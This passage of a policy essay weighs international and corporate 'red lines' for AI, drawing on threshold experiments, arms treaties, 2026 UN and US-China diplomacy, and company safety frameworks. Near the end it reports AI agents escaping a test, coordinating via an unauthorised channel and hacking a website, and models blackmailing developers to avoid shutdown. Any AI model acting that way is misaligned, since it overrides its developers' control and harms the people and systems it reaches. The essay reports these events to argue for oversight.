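| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the six groups that were not certain to be safe still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss. In the third row, every group suffered it. Players there knew the threshold to within ten chips either way. That precision would be extraordinary for a climate tipping point, and even more so for a dangerous threshold in AI.

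### Warnings that arrive during the game

Players in both of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments made a single decision. Countries and companies can watch one another for years and adjust their behavior, so Hurlstone and colleagues returned to a ten-round game like Milinski's, with 240 people in Australia. When players knew that the threshold was $120, groups averaged a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, the average was 42 percent, so repeated play reduced the effect of uncertainty but did not eliminate it.

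In two other versions, players started with the same wide range and received a surprise warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 did not help, and groups' average chance of escape was 38 percent. With a warning that narrowed it to between $108 and $132, the average was 61 percent. But each version had only ten groups, so the difference between 61 and 42 percent could be due to luck.

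Even after the better warning, most groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the range. Raising $132 would have made them completely safe and cost each player only $2 more, but just two groups in ten did so. An early red line depends on a safety margin like the one most of these groups declined to buy.

### What this implies for AI

No one can locate AI's point of no return to within 10 percent. The earlier illustration of safety margins allowed for an error of a factor of four, and the real error may be larger. If labs behave like the players, they could all agree that a point of no return exists, sincerely want to avoid it, and still keep moving toward it because each small step adds little risk. Fear of a point of no return is therefore a poor basis for cooperation when no one knows where it is.

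The situation is not hopeless, though, because the result depends on the stakes. If each player had stood to lose €95 or more instead of €15, even the range of 100 to 200 would have passed the test in the formula. For someone who believes that losing control of AI would kill everyone, X is enormous. But a lab that expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by going ahead also faces a very large cost of holding back, and its leaders may not believe in the catastrophe at all. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) finds in a theoretical model that even if every country knows where the threshold is, treaties usually fail to prevent a catastrophe when the net benefit of avoiding it is fairly low.

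A red line replaces an unknown boundary with one that people have chosen, but the experiment suggests that announcing it may not be enough. The players with hidden thresholds could all see one another's proposed targets, which averaged about 166 chips, yet they then bought fewer than half that number. Missing the target carried no penalty of its own, so the target did not change what a player stood to lose.

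A large enough fine would have changed the players' incentives. Suppose the group agrees that each player will buy 20 chips and fines anyone who buys fewer. If everyone else complies, the most profitable way to cheat is to buy only the ten cheap chips. The cheat saves €10 but loses 50 cents in returns and, on average, another €1.50 because disaster is now 10 percentage points more likely. That leaves a gain of €8, so a certain fine of more than €8 makes buying all 20 chips the better choice, even though the threshold is as uncertain as before. Each player would then end up with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought any chips.

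Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about climate policy. When the threat of environmental disaster is too uncertain to deter anyone, countries have to impose penalties themselves, as they did when they restricted trade to protect the ozone layer. The equivalent penalty for crossing an AI red line might be cutting off a developer's supply of chips. An agreed line probably does little on its own, but it gives governments a definite point at which to apply the penalty.

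Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski and others that is the closest of these games to an early red line. Groups had to reach an intermediate target by the middle of the game as well as a final target at the end. Contributions rose before the first deadline and then dropped sharply, but groups became modestly more likely to reach the final target.

Preventing catastrophe may be harder with AI than in the games, because a generous player can make up for one who buys too few chips. If a single developer can lose control of a system that endangers everyone, restraint by the others won't compensate. Even in the games, one player can cause a group to fail. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, 10 percent of the groups that knew the threshold failed because of 1 percent of the players in those groups. There were two such failures, and in each, one player bought far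 fewer chips than promised.

### Students are not states

The players in Germany were students who could lose €15. How much does their behaviour say about governments or AI companies?

The incentive to hold back comes from simple arithmetic, so a finance minister would face it too. Barrett and Dannenberg also never told their players the game was about climate change, so the results don't depend on opinions about the climate. It is reasonable to expect that uncertainty about a threshold makes cooperation harder for states as well.

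The range of about 16 chips applies only to a game with those prices. The players were equals, whereas a few companies and two countries lead in AI. The players also knew the odds, because they could watch the wheel that set them. With AI, people disagree about whether a threshold exists, and the side that gains from going ahead can find an expert who doubts it.

The small stakes could bias the results in either direction. A president who might lose a country would probably think harder than a student who might lose the price of a meal, but the president also has generals and investors warning that the other side is about to win. States can also do things that the game didn't allow, such as inspecting one another, paying a reluctant country to join or punishing one that cheats.

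### Do voters punish a broken commitment?

One possible penalty needs no treaty: the audience cost that voters may impose on a leader who abandons a public red line.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used experiments inside opinion surveys to test whether a president loses public approval by making a threat and not carrying it out. In the basic version, American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had promised to stay out and did so. Others read that the president had threatened to push back the invaders and then did nothing. American troops stayed out in both stories, but 33 percent disapproved of the president who had promised to stay out, and 49 percent disapproved of the one who had backed down. This 16-point gap was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

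Later researchers have questioned what this gap means. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, found that people punish a leader both for inconsistency and for threatening force at all, so part of the 16 points may come from people who never wanted the threat. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare how much support a president loses by backing down with how much he loses by going to war. A president who expects to lose 16 points by backing down and 25 by fighting will back down, and a rival with access to the polls will know this.

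Many AI red lines are promises of restraint, so the most relevant follow-up is *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy and colleagues, 2015), which also tested the reverse case, in which a president promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. The president lost support for this too, but less than for backing down from a threat. A government that promised not to let AI improve itself unsupervised, and then allowed it, might likewise lose some support at home, though fairly little.

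A government that crossed an AI red line might lose less public support than the surveys suggest. Tomz's respondents read a short, clear account of a president who said one thing and did another. A government that crossed an AI red line would deny it, perhaps on the grounds that a human had technically approved each step, and most voters would have no way to check. None of these surveys was about AI, and voters may care less about a training run than about a war.

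### Simulated AI crises

Officials have also practised for AI crises in role-playing exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as cabinet ministers during a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing. In the second part, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the ministers lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

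The officials had no agreed trigger for treating the attacks as a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. Both problems would delay a response, which is a reason to draw a red line earlier. Afterwards, the officials listed agreeing on escalation thresholds in advance as one of their priorities. No group in the exercises already had such thresholds, so the results don't show how much time having them would save.

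A precise threshold doesn't help much if people disagree about what lies beyond it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of an exercise by the research organisation RAND about a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI roughly as capable as people at most intellectual work. Participants advised the American president. They first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold, which it said amounted to AGI, and asked the government for help.

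Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried most about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. The first group saw a prize that one country would win, while the second saw a loss that both would share. The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory games never had this disagreement, because everyone in a group lost the same amount.

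A known deadline can make escalation more likely if only one side expects to lose when it arrives. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In the games without a deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was cautious, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of them and losing every match against the other two models. In the games with a deadline, after which the result would be final, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its matches, sometimes by striking at the last moment against an opponent that had learned to expect restraint. A country that expects a rival's AI project to leave it powerless by a certain date would have a similar reason to attack first.

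Payne's models were also hard to deter. When one model threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had reason to believe each other's threats, and their game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and their game lasted the full 40 turns. Each model played itself only once, so these games are thin evidence that credible threats are dangerous.

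A better reason not to read too much into the simulation is that human leaders make concessions and the models never did. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, and chose none in more than 300 turns. In 1962, Nikita Khrushchev took Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and John F. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey.

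## International prohibitions, from earlier weapons to AI

Governments have used treaties to ban dangerous weapons and technologies for more than a century. Unlike student games and simulated crises, those treaties involved real governments and real stakes, although none dealt with anything quite like AI. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines cite several agreements as evidence that international red lines are possible, including treaties on biological and chemical weapons, landmines and the ozone layer, and a UN declaration on human cloning.

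Campaigners understandably cite the prohibitions that worked. The organisers don't mention the Hague Declaration of 1899, in which Germany, France and other states promised, before gas warfare had begun, not to use shells designed to spread poison gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which the wording didn't cover, and both sides were soon using gas. The organisers cite the Biological Weapons Convention but don't mention that the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

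| Agreement | Timing | Time taken | How others can check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Before wide use | 9 years from first proposal | No inspections | No known large-scale use |
| Human cloning, 2005 | Before any known case | 4 years from first proposal | No checks, and not binding | No confirmed birth of a cloned human |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | After mass deaths | 68 years from a ban on use | International inspectors | Declared stocks destroyed, some cheating |
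| Landmines, 1997 | After mass casualties | 5 years from start of campaign | Members report on themselves | Far fewer casualties, but big powers stayed out |
| Ozone layer, 1987 | After damage began, before the worst of it | 13 years from first scientific warning | National reports and air samples | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Before wide use, apart from Japan's attacks on China | 4 years from first proposal | No inspections | Large secret Soviet violation |

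### Two bans that came early

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers, which several armies were developing. The International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together military and medical experts to describe what such weapons would do. By 1995 China was marketing a portable model. The Pentagon opposed a ban until that September. In October, governments adopted a protocol that prohibits using blinding lasers or supplying them to anyone else.

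The protocol does not provide for inspections, and countries may still develop and build the weapons. It seems to have held anyway, probably because armies gave up little by accepting it. They had other ways to stop enemy soldiers, and they kept the lasers they valued most, for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Of the proposed AI red lines, the one on unauthorised self-copying is the most similar, because accepting it would also mean giving up little.

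The UN declaration on human cloning is a weaker precedent than it looks. Almost every government opposed cloning babies, and in 2001 France and Germany asked the UN for a binding treaty against it. But the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain, Belgium and China wanted to allow. The talks produced no treaty, and in 2005 the General Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

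The norm against cloning babies existed before this declaration, which the Global Call's organisers credit with establishing "a crucial global norm". National laws and the high failure rate of cloning in animals probably did more than the declaration to uphold it. Nearly all governments wanted a treaty, but they didn't get one because some tried to attach a second ban that many did not want. An AI treaty that combined a red line on biological weapons with one on self-improvement could fail for the same reason.

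### Bans that followed the harm

Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. In 1925 governments banned its use in war but not its possession, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Italy later used gas in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens. Governments did not sign a convention against possessing chemical weapons until 1993.

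This convention has the strongest checks of any prohibition in the table. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories as well as military sites. The chemical industry accepted these inspections, and AI companies might one day have to accept similar ones at data centres. The inspectors have overseen the destruction of all the stockpiles that members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Undeclared weapons are harder to find, as the case of Syria showed.

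Campaigners and middle-sized states produced the landmine treaty in five years, while mines were killing or injuring more than 20,000 people a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but casualties still fell sharply, partly because the treaty made mines disreputable even among some countries outside it. The Global Call's organisers see this as proof that a determined coalition can make binding rules without the largest powers.

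The coalition has since shrunk. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared Russia, which had laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. They had kept to the ban for years while Russia ignored it, but gave it up when the danger felt close. An AI red line without the United States and China would face this problem from the start. It would also do less good than the mine ban, because a country that gives up mines protects its own people from them, while giving up frontier AI would still leave a country exposed to AI built elsewhere.

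### The ozone layer

Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. By then the damage was measurable, but most of the skin cancers it would cause were still decades away.

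The Montreal Protocol at first required countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Governments tightened it to a complete phase-out in 1990, after better evidence and cheaper substitutes became available. This fits the argument for starting early with a modest rule and agreeing in advance to review it. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer countries to comply, which made joining worthwhile for nearly everyone.

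Air measurements can reveal violations of the ban on CFCs. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. AI has no comparable test. Large data centres are visible from space, but satellite images don't show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or designing a new AI system.

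### The treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids developing or possessing biological weapons, looks like a model early red line. Few armies had ever used them, Richard Nixon had already given up the American ones in 1969, and governments agreed on the text within four years of the first proposal.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax, killing more than 60 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the size of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

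The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and a country that suspected cheating could complain only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Equipment was also weak evidence of cheating, since a tank that grows bacteria for a weapon can grow them for a vaccine. The treaty failed to reassure even the Soviets, who were violating it. Ken Alibek, who helped run their weapons programme before he emigrated, said he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same.

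Governments later spent six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the result in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets. Proposals to inspect AI laboratories will face the same two objections.

### Obama's red line in Syria

In August 2012 a reporter asked Barack Obama what might lead him to use force in Syria's civil war. He answered that the red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He warned of "enormous consequences" if Syria crossed it, but he didn't say what they would be or define "a whole bunch".

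Syrian forces began with small chemical attacks. In June 2013 the American government concluded that these had taken place, and it promised the rebels military aid. On 21 August, rockets filled with sarin hit suburbs of Damascus. The American government counted 1,429 dead, though other estimates were lower. Britain's Parliament voted against joining a military response, and Obama asked Congress to authorize one, which it seemed likely to refuse.

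Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the convention within weeks, and by the following summer about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals had left the country. But Syria had kept some of its capability. A sarin attack in April 2017 killed more than 80 people, and Donald Trump responded by ordering a strike with 59 cruise missiles.

Obama's threat failed to deter the attack, and critics cite the episode as a warning against bluffing. But the possibility of American strikes probably helped persuade Russia and Syria to accept disarmament, which removed far more of the arsenal than a few days of bombing would have. For anyone planning an AI red line, Obama's main mistake was not settling in advance what would trigger a response and what that response would be. His government then had to seek political support in the days after a massacre, and its hesitation was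 public.

### How far the precedents carry

In these six cases, a small sample mostly picked by campaigners, banning something early did not reliably make the ban last. How much governments wanted what they were giving up and how easily others could see violations seem to have mattered more. Blinding lasers were easy to give up. CFCs were valuable, but violations were visible and substitutes became available. The ban on biological weapons, which were easy to hide and attractive to at least one great power, failed worst.

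Advanced AI is closer to biological weapons than to blinding laser weapons, both in its appeal to governments and in the difficulty of verifying a ban. Governments want it far more than they ever wanted anthrax, and much of the work takes place on ordinary-looking computers. But AI depends on scarce chips, which few companies can make, so inspectors would have more to look for than in a vaccine factory.

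Speed is another difficulty. The quickest agreements in the table took about four years. If AI capability doubled every four months, as in the earlier illustration of safety margins, it would double 12 times in that period and grow about 4,000-fold. Governments can sometimes move much faster. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow took only ten days to agree to ban nuclear tests above ground, though they had been discussing test bans since 1958 and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them the autumn before.

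### The first lines on AI

In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation that rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The Global Call's organisers count it among the red lines that already exist. But the recommendation is not binding, and China, which operates one of the world's largest surveillance systems, supported it. The United States was not a member at the time.

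At a meeting in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Neither government had announced plans to do otherwise, so the promise required little change. It also leaves room for AI to influence a decision to launch, for example by analysing radar signals and recommending a response within minutes. Outsiders cannot check whether the promise is kept, because nuclear command systems are highly secret. The statement is useful mainly as a starting point for a more precise commitment.

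Trump may have widened Biden's 2024 statement with Xi. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The reported agreement covers many more decisions than the 2024 statement, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", since it could describe a soldier who approves a hundred computer-selected targets an hour.

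The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, has legal force. Since February 2025 it has banned eight practices, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, reading employees' emotions at work and building databases of faces scraped from the internet. Companies can be fined up to 7 percent of their worldwide turnover for a violation. All eight bans apply to uses of AI, and several have exceptions. For instance, police may scan faces in public in real time to find a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack.

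In December 2026, the European Commission announced that a further ban had begun to apply to "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Nudify apps had existed since at least 2019, but lawmakers left them out of the original list of bans. They added the ban after users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and children around the start of 2026.

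The new red line therefore came after the harm, but within a year of the scandal. That is quick for a law, and it suggests that governments can act without planning far ahead. But legislators had time to learn from the abuse because society could survive it, although the victims suffered greatly. Legislating after the fact would not work for a harm that left nobody able to legislate.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty contains no red lines because governments found the question too hard to settle together. Instead, it calls on each member to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

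### National laws outside the United States and China

Most countries must deal with AI models built by foreign companies. Schwab and colleagues, whose count of prohibitions appears above, studied how 20 such jurisdictions have responded. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing serious risks, testing models, prohibiting some things outright, and reporting incidents. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to test their models.

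Most of the prohibitions cover how people use a system rather than what it can do, so they usually can't be enforced until someone misuses it. But models acquire the most dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or resisting shutdown, during training. National law therefore offers the least protection against the most serious potential harms. Almost none of the public bodies that test AI models can act on what they find.

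The study also sets out a sceptical argument by the analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks countries without a leading developer can't do much to restrain one. In Leicht's view, international agreements can't bind an American government determined to control its own AI development, and even the EU has repeatedly delayed putting its AI Act into effect. Leicht would rather these countries concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. Schwab and colleagues reply that countries can close many gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement. One of them works for The Future Society, which helps to run the Global Call, but their figures suggest that few of these governments have yet adopted domestically the kind of rule that campaigners want them to agree on internationally.

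National bans have less effect abroad in AI than they have had in other fields. European privacy law changed how companies handled data worldwide because running two separate systems was expensive. An AI company, however, can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe. This would change only if a rule forced the company to alter the model itself, as a strict red line on the model's behaviour would.

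### The road through Delhi and Geneva

The Global Call demanded working red lines by the end of 2026, but the timetable its organisers published would at most have begun treaty negotiations by then. Governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, and a UN meeting in Geneva in July would produce a clearer list. By December, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations on a treaty or a group of willing countries would begin them.

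The campaign held a workshop at the Delhi summit, one of six it organised in five countries within six months. Its list of achievements since the launch includes no endorsement of red lines by the governments at the summit. The organisers report that participants at every workshop independently identified the same six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This agreement is encouraging, although the groups were not fully independent because the same campaign convened them all.

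The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United Nations' *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called for worldwide controls and proposed a child safety pledge. Part of the pledge comes close to a red line, because it says no company should let its AI generate sexual images of children. The UN scheduled the second Dialogue for May 2027, five months after the campaign's deadline.

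Later that month, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test, coordinated with one another through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Schwab and colleagues cite an analysis by Chatham House, a British research institute, which argues that meaningful global coordination will be feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. The Hugging Face attack was small by that standard, but the diplomacy became noticeably more urgent afterwards.

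On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He asked for international agreement on what AI must never be allowed to do (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He considers an AI system too powerful if it escapes from its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. By that standard, some developers had already built systems that were too powerful, because OpenAI's agents had escaped two months earlier and several companies had seen blackmail in their own tests.

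Türk addressed his appeal to the countries that host AI developers and to those in their supply chains. The second group includes the Netherlands, where ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. This gives the country a means of pressure that most countries without a leading AI developer lack.

### The leaders' call

Two weeks later, Finland and Norway led a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first version listed 22 people from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan were not on that list.

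The statement declares that AI must remain under human direction and control, but it contains no specific prohibitions. It asks companies for testing before release, with independent evaluators, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. Its most original request is for UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

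This would be a tripwire that triggers a meeting. A meeting could save time, even if it sounds weak next to sanctions or sabotage. In the earlier illustration, governments spent six of the 12 months of their response deciding what to do. An institution with agreed tests and a standing duty to call them together could shorten that. The benefit depends on questions the leaders left open, including what the thresholds are, who measures them and whether the country where the model was built has to attend. As things stand, that country probably wouldn't be a signatory.

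Finland, Estonia and Latvia all signed within a year or so of leaving the landmine treaty, which is a reason for some caution. Their leaders may be sincere about AI and still give up a red line if it seemed to leave their countries defenceless.

Leaders and ministers raised AI in 128 of 194 speeches to the UN General Assembly that month, up from five speeches four years earlier (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which had not signed the leaders' call, organised it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

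### One specific line

On 24 September three civil society groups published a more concrete demand, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). It proposes a red line on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Two of the groups, The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety, also run the Global Call, which a year earlier had asked governments to choose their own red lines.

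The statement asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The proposal is therefore a conditional moratorium rather than a permanent ban. The reason given is that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and systems that improve themselves would widen the gap. The companies have written their own limits, but they also measure and judge their own compliance. Governments should therefore use those limits to set a common threshold that outsiders verify.

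To enforce it, the groups propose an independent authority that could require developers to prove that their most capable systems are safe, including those used only inside the company. Internal use matters because a developer could automate its research for months before releasing anything. Auditors, not companies, would choose what to test and could publish the results. Governments would also prepare ways to shut systems down in a crisis.

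The statement postpones the hardest part, which is deciding where the threshold should be. By 28 September, four days after its release, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed it. The Global Call, which does not require any particular red line, has more than 300 prominent supporters. The comparison isn't quite fair because the statement was so new, but specific demands usually attract fewer supporters than general ones.

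Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, went further and called for licences for AI companies, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. He wants every country to enforce these measures immediately and to bar companies that can't comply from its market. Large markets such as the EU could do this without waiting for a treaty, if they were willing to lose access to the best models.

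### What Washington objects to

The American government opposes nearly all of this. In September 2026, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. He also said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In November, Bloomberg quoted Trump telling foreign leaders, "we oppose any form of robust regulation."

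His government prefers promises from the industry. At the end of September, after a meeting at the White House, technology companies signed a "morally binding" agreement to police themselves (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). The Global Call's organisers list Vice President J.D. Vance among political leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with the government's position.

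The United States has a serious argument for its position. Nearly all the leading developers are American, so a global rule would restrict the United States more than the countries voting for it. If China signed and then cheated, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, the United States would have given up its lead for nothing. This is a strong argument against an agreement without inspections, but a much weaker one against talks on how inspections could work. If the United States refuses those talks, it can't find out whether reliable inspections are possible.

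### What Beijing offers

China's public statements are closer to what campaigners want. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in 2025, and Xi Jinping said during his visit to Washington in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). After Xi and the US president met again in November, a headline listed alongside Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) reported that Xi had applied the same principle to both countries.

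China has given up little so far by making these statements. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a leading Beijing university, observes that the Chinese government has not publicly set out a clear agenda for its talks with Washington, which has let the United States shape much of the discussion. When the two countries first held official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Chinese delegation was made up of diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its restrictions on chip exports. Carnegie advises against easing those restrictions in exchange for safety promises.

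China also has an interest in rules that slow the country leading in AI. That doesn't make its statements false, since a country that is behind may want a red line for both safety and advantage. If the line held, the rest of the world would benefit whatever China's motive.

### A hotline between the two

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, as The Next Web reported in *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. In September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which describe the same arrangement. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue.

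The channel could make a red line safer, though it is not one itself. If an AI agent from one country attacked the other's banks, a quick message could prevent the victim from treating an accident as an act of war. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, points out that such a channel works only after something has gone wrong, and thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two governments expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, so they may already be moving toward that discussion.

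MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want US-China talks on AI to remain a modest technical exchange, without negotiations, on topics such as cyberattacks and AI help with weapons. A threshold only works if both countries measure it the same way, and engineers can compare tests without either president having to accept a limit, so the exchange could be useful even if campaigners find it timid. The talks on nuclear testing also began with scientists, who met in 1958 to work out how to detect an explosion.

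### The deadline

By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on international red lines for AI, and the campaign's deadline will almost certainly pass without them. On 24 November, Guterres told the Security Council that countries still needed to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, shared ways to evaluate and verify the risks, and a framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Euronews reported that he wanted the framework within a year, which moves the target to late 2027. That framework may also contain no outright prohibitions.

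Guterres has seen a similar deadline slip before. In 2023 he called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and in the same November speech he again urged governments to begin negotiating one. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers. This time armies began using the weapons before a treaty was agreed, and by July 2026 the UN was describing "killer robots" as already the norm on the battlefield.

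Governments may be able to set some red lines more quickly through existing treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its members to outlaw helping anyone, in any way, to make a chemical weapon. In March 2026 the organisation that enforces the convention published a report that begins to list how people could misuse AI to make such weapons. The convention's members, which include the United States and China, could agree on tests for AI models without writing a new treaty. No existing treaty gives governments a similar starting point for a red line on recursive self-improvement.

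## What AI companies did with the limits they set themselves

A company can adopt a limit in weeks, without waiting for a treaty. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, promised to publish frameworks for managing the worst risks of their models. Each company would explain when a risk would be "deemed intolerable". If safeguards could not keep a model below that level, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government, which co-hosted the summit. The government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025.

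Taken literally, the pledge was a red line against building a system too dangerous to control. But each company chose its own threshold, ran its own tests and judged its own safeguards, and the pledge included no penalty for breaking it.

### From threshold to halt

The frameworks have much in common, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, works like this:

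1. OpenAI names abilities that could lead to severe harm in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each area, High and Critical.
2. Staff test new models against the thresholds. They need to draw out a model's full abilities, because a weak test would make it look safer than it is.
3. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.
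4. If the safeguards for a Critical model aren't ready, development halts until they are.

Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Nobody outside the company has a vote. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first announce the change and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

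Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since built on such frameworks, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. California requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they may change it, including its limits, if they publish the new version and their reasons.

### Two definitions of runaway progress

OpenAI sets its Critical level for self-improvement at either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. Anthropic used to have two levels. The first, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, according to Anthropic's record of its policy changes. The second, AI R&D-5, was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically, which Anthropic defined as fitting two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 pace into one year.

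The baselines differ slightly, but an industry moving at three times its old pace would have crossed Anthropic's line without triggering OpenAI's late sign.

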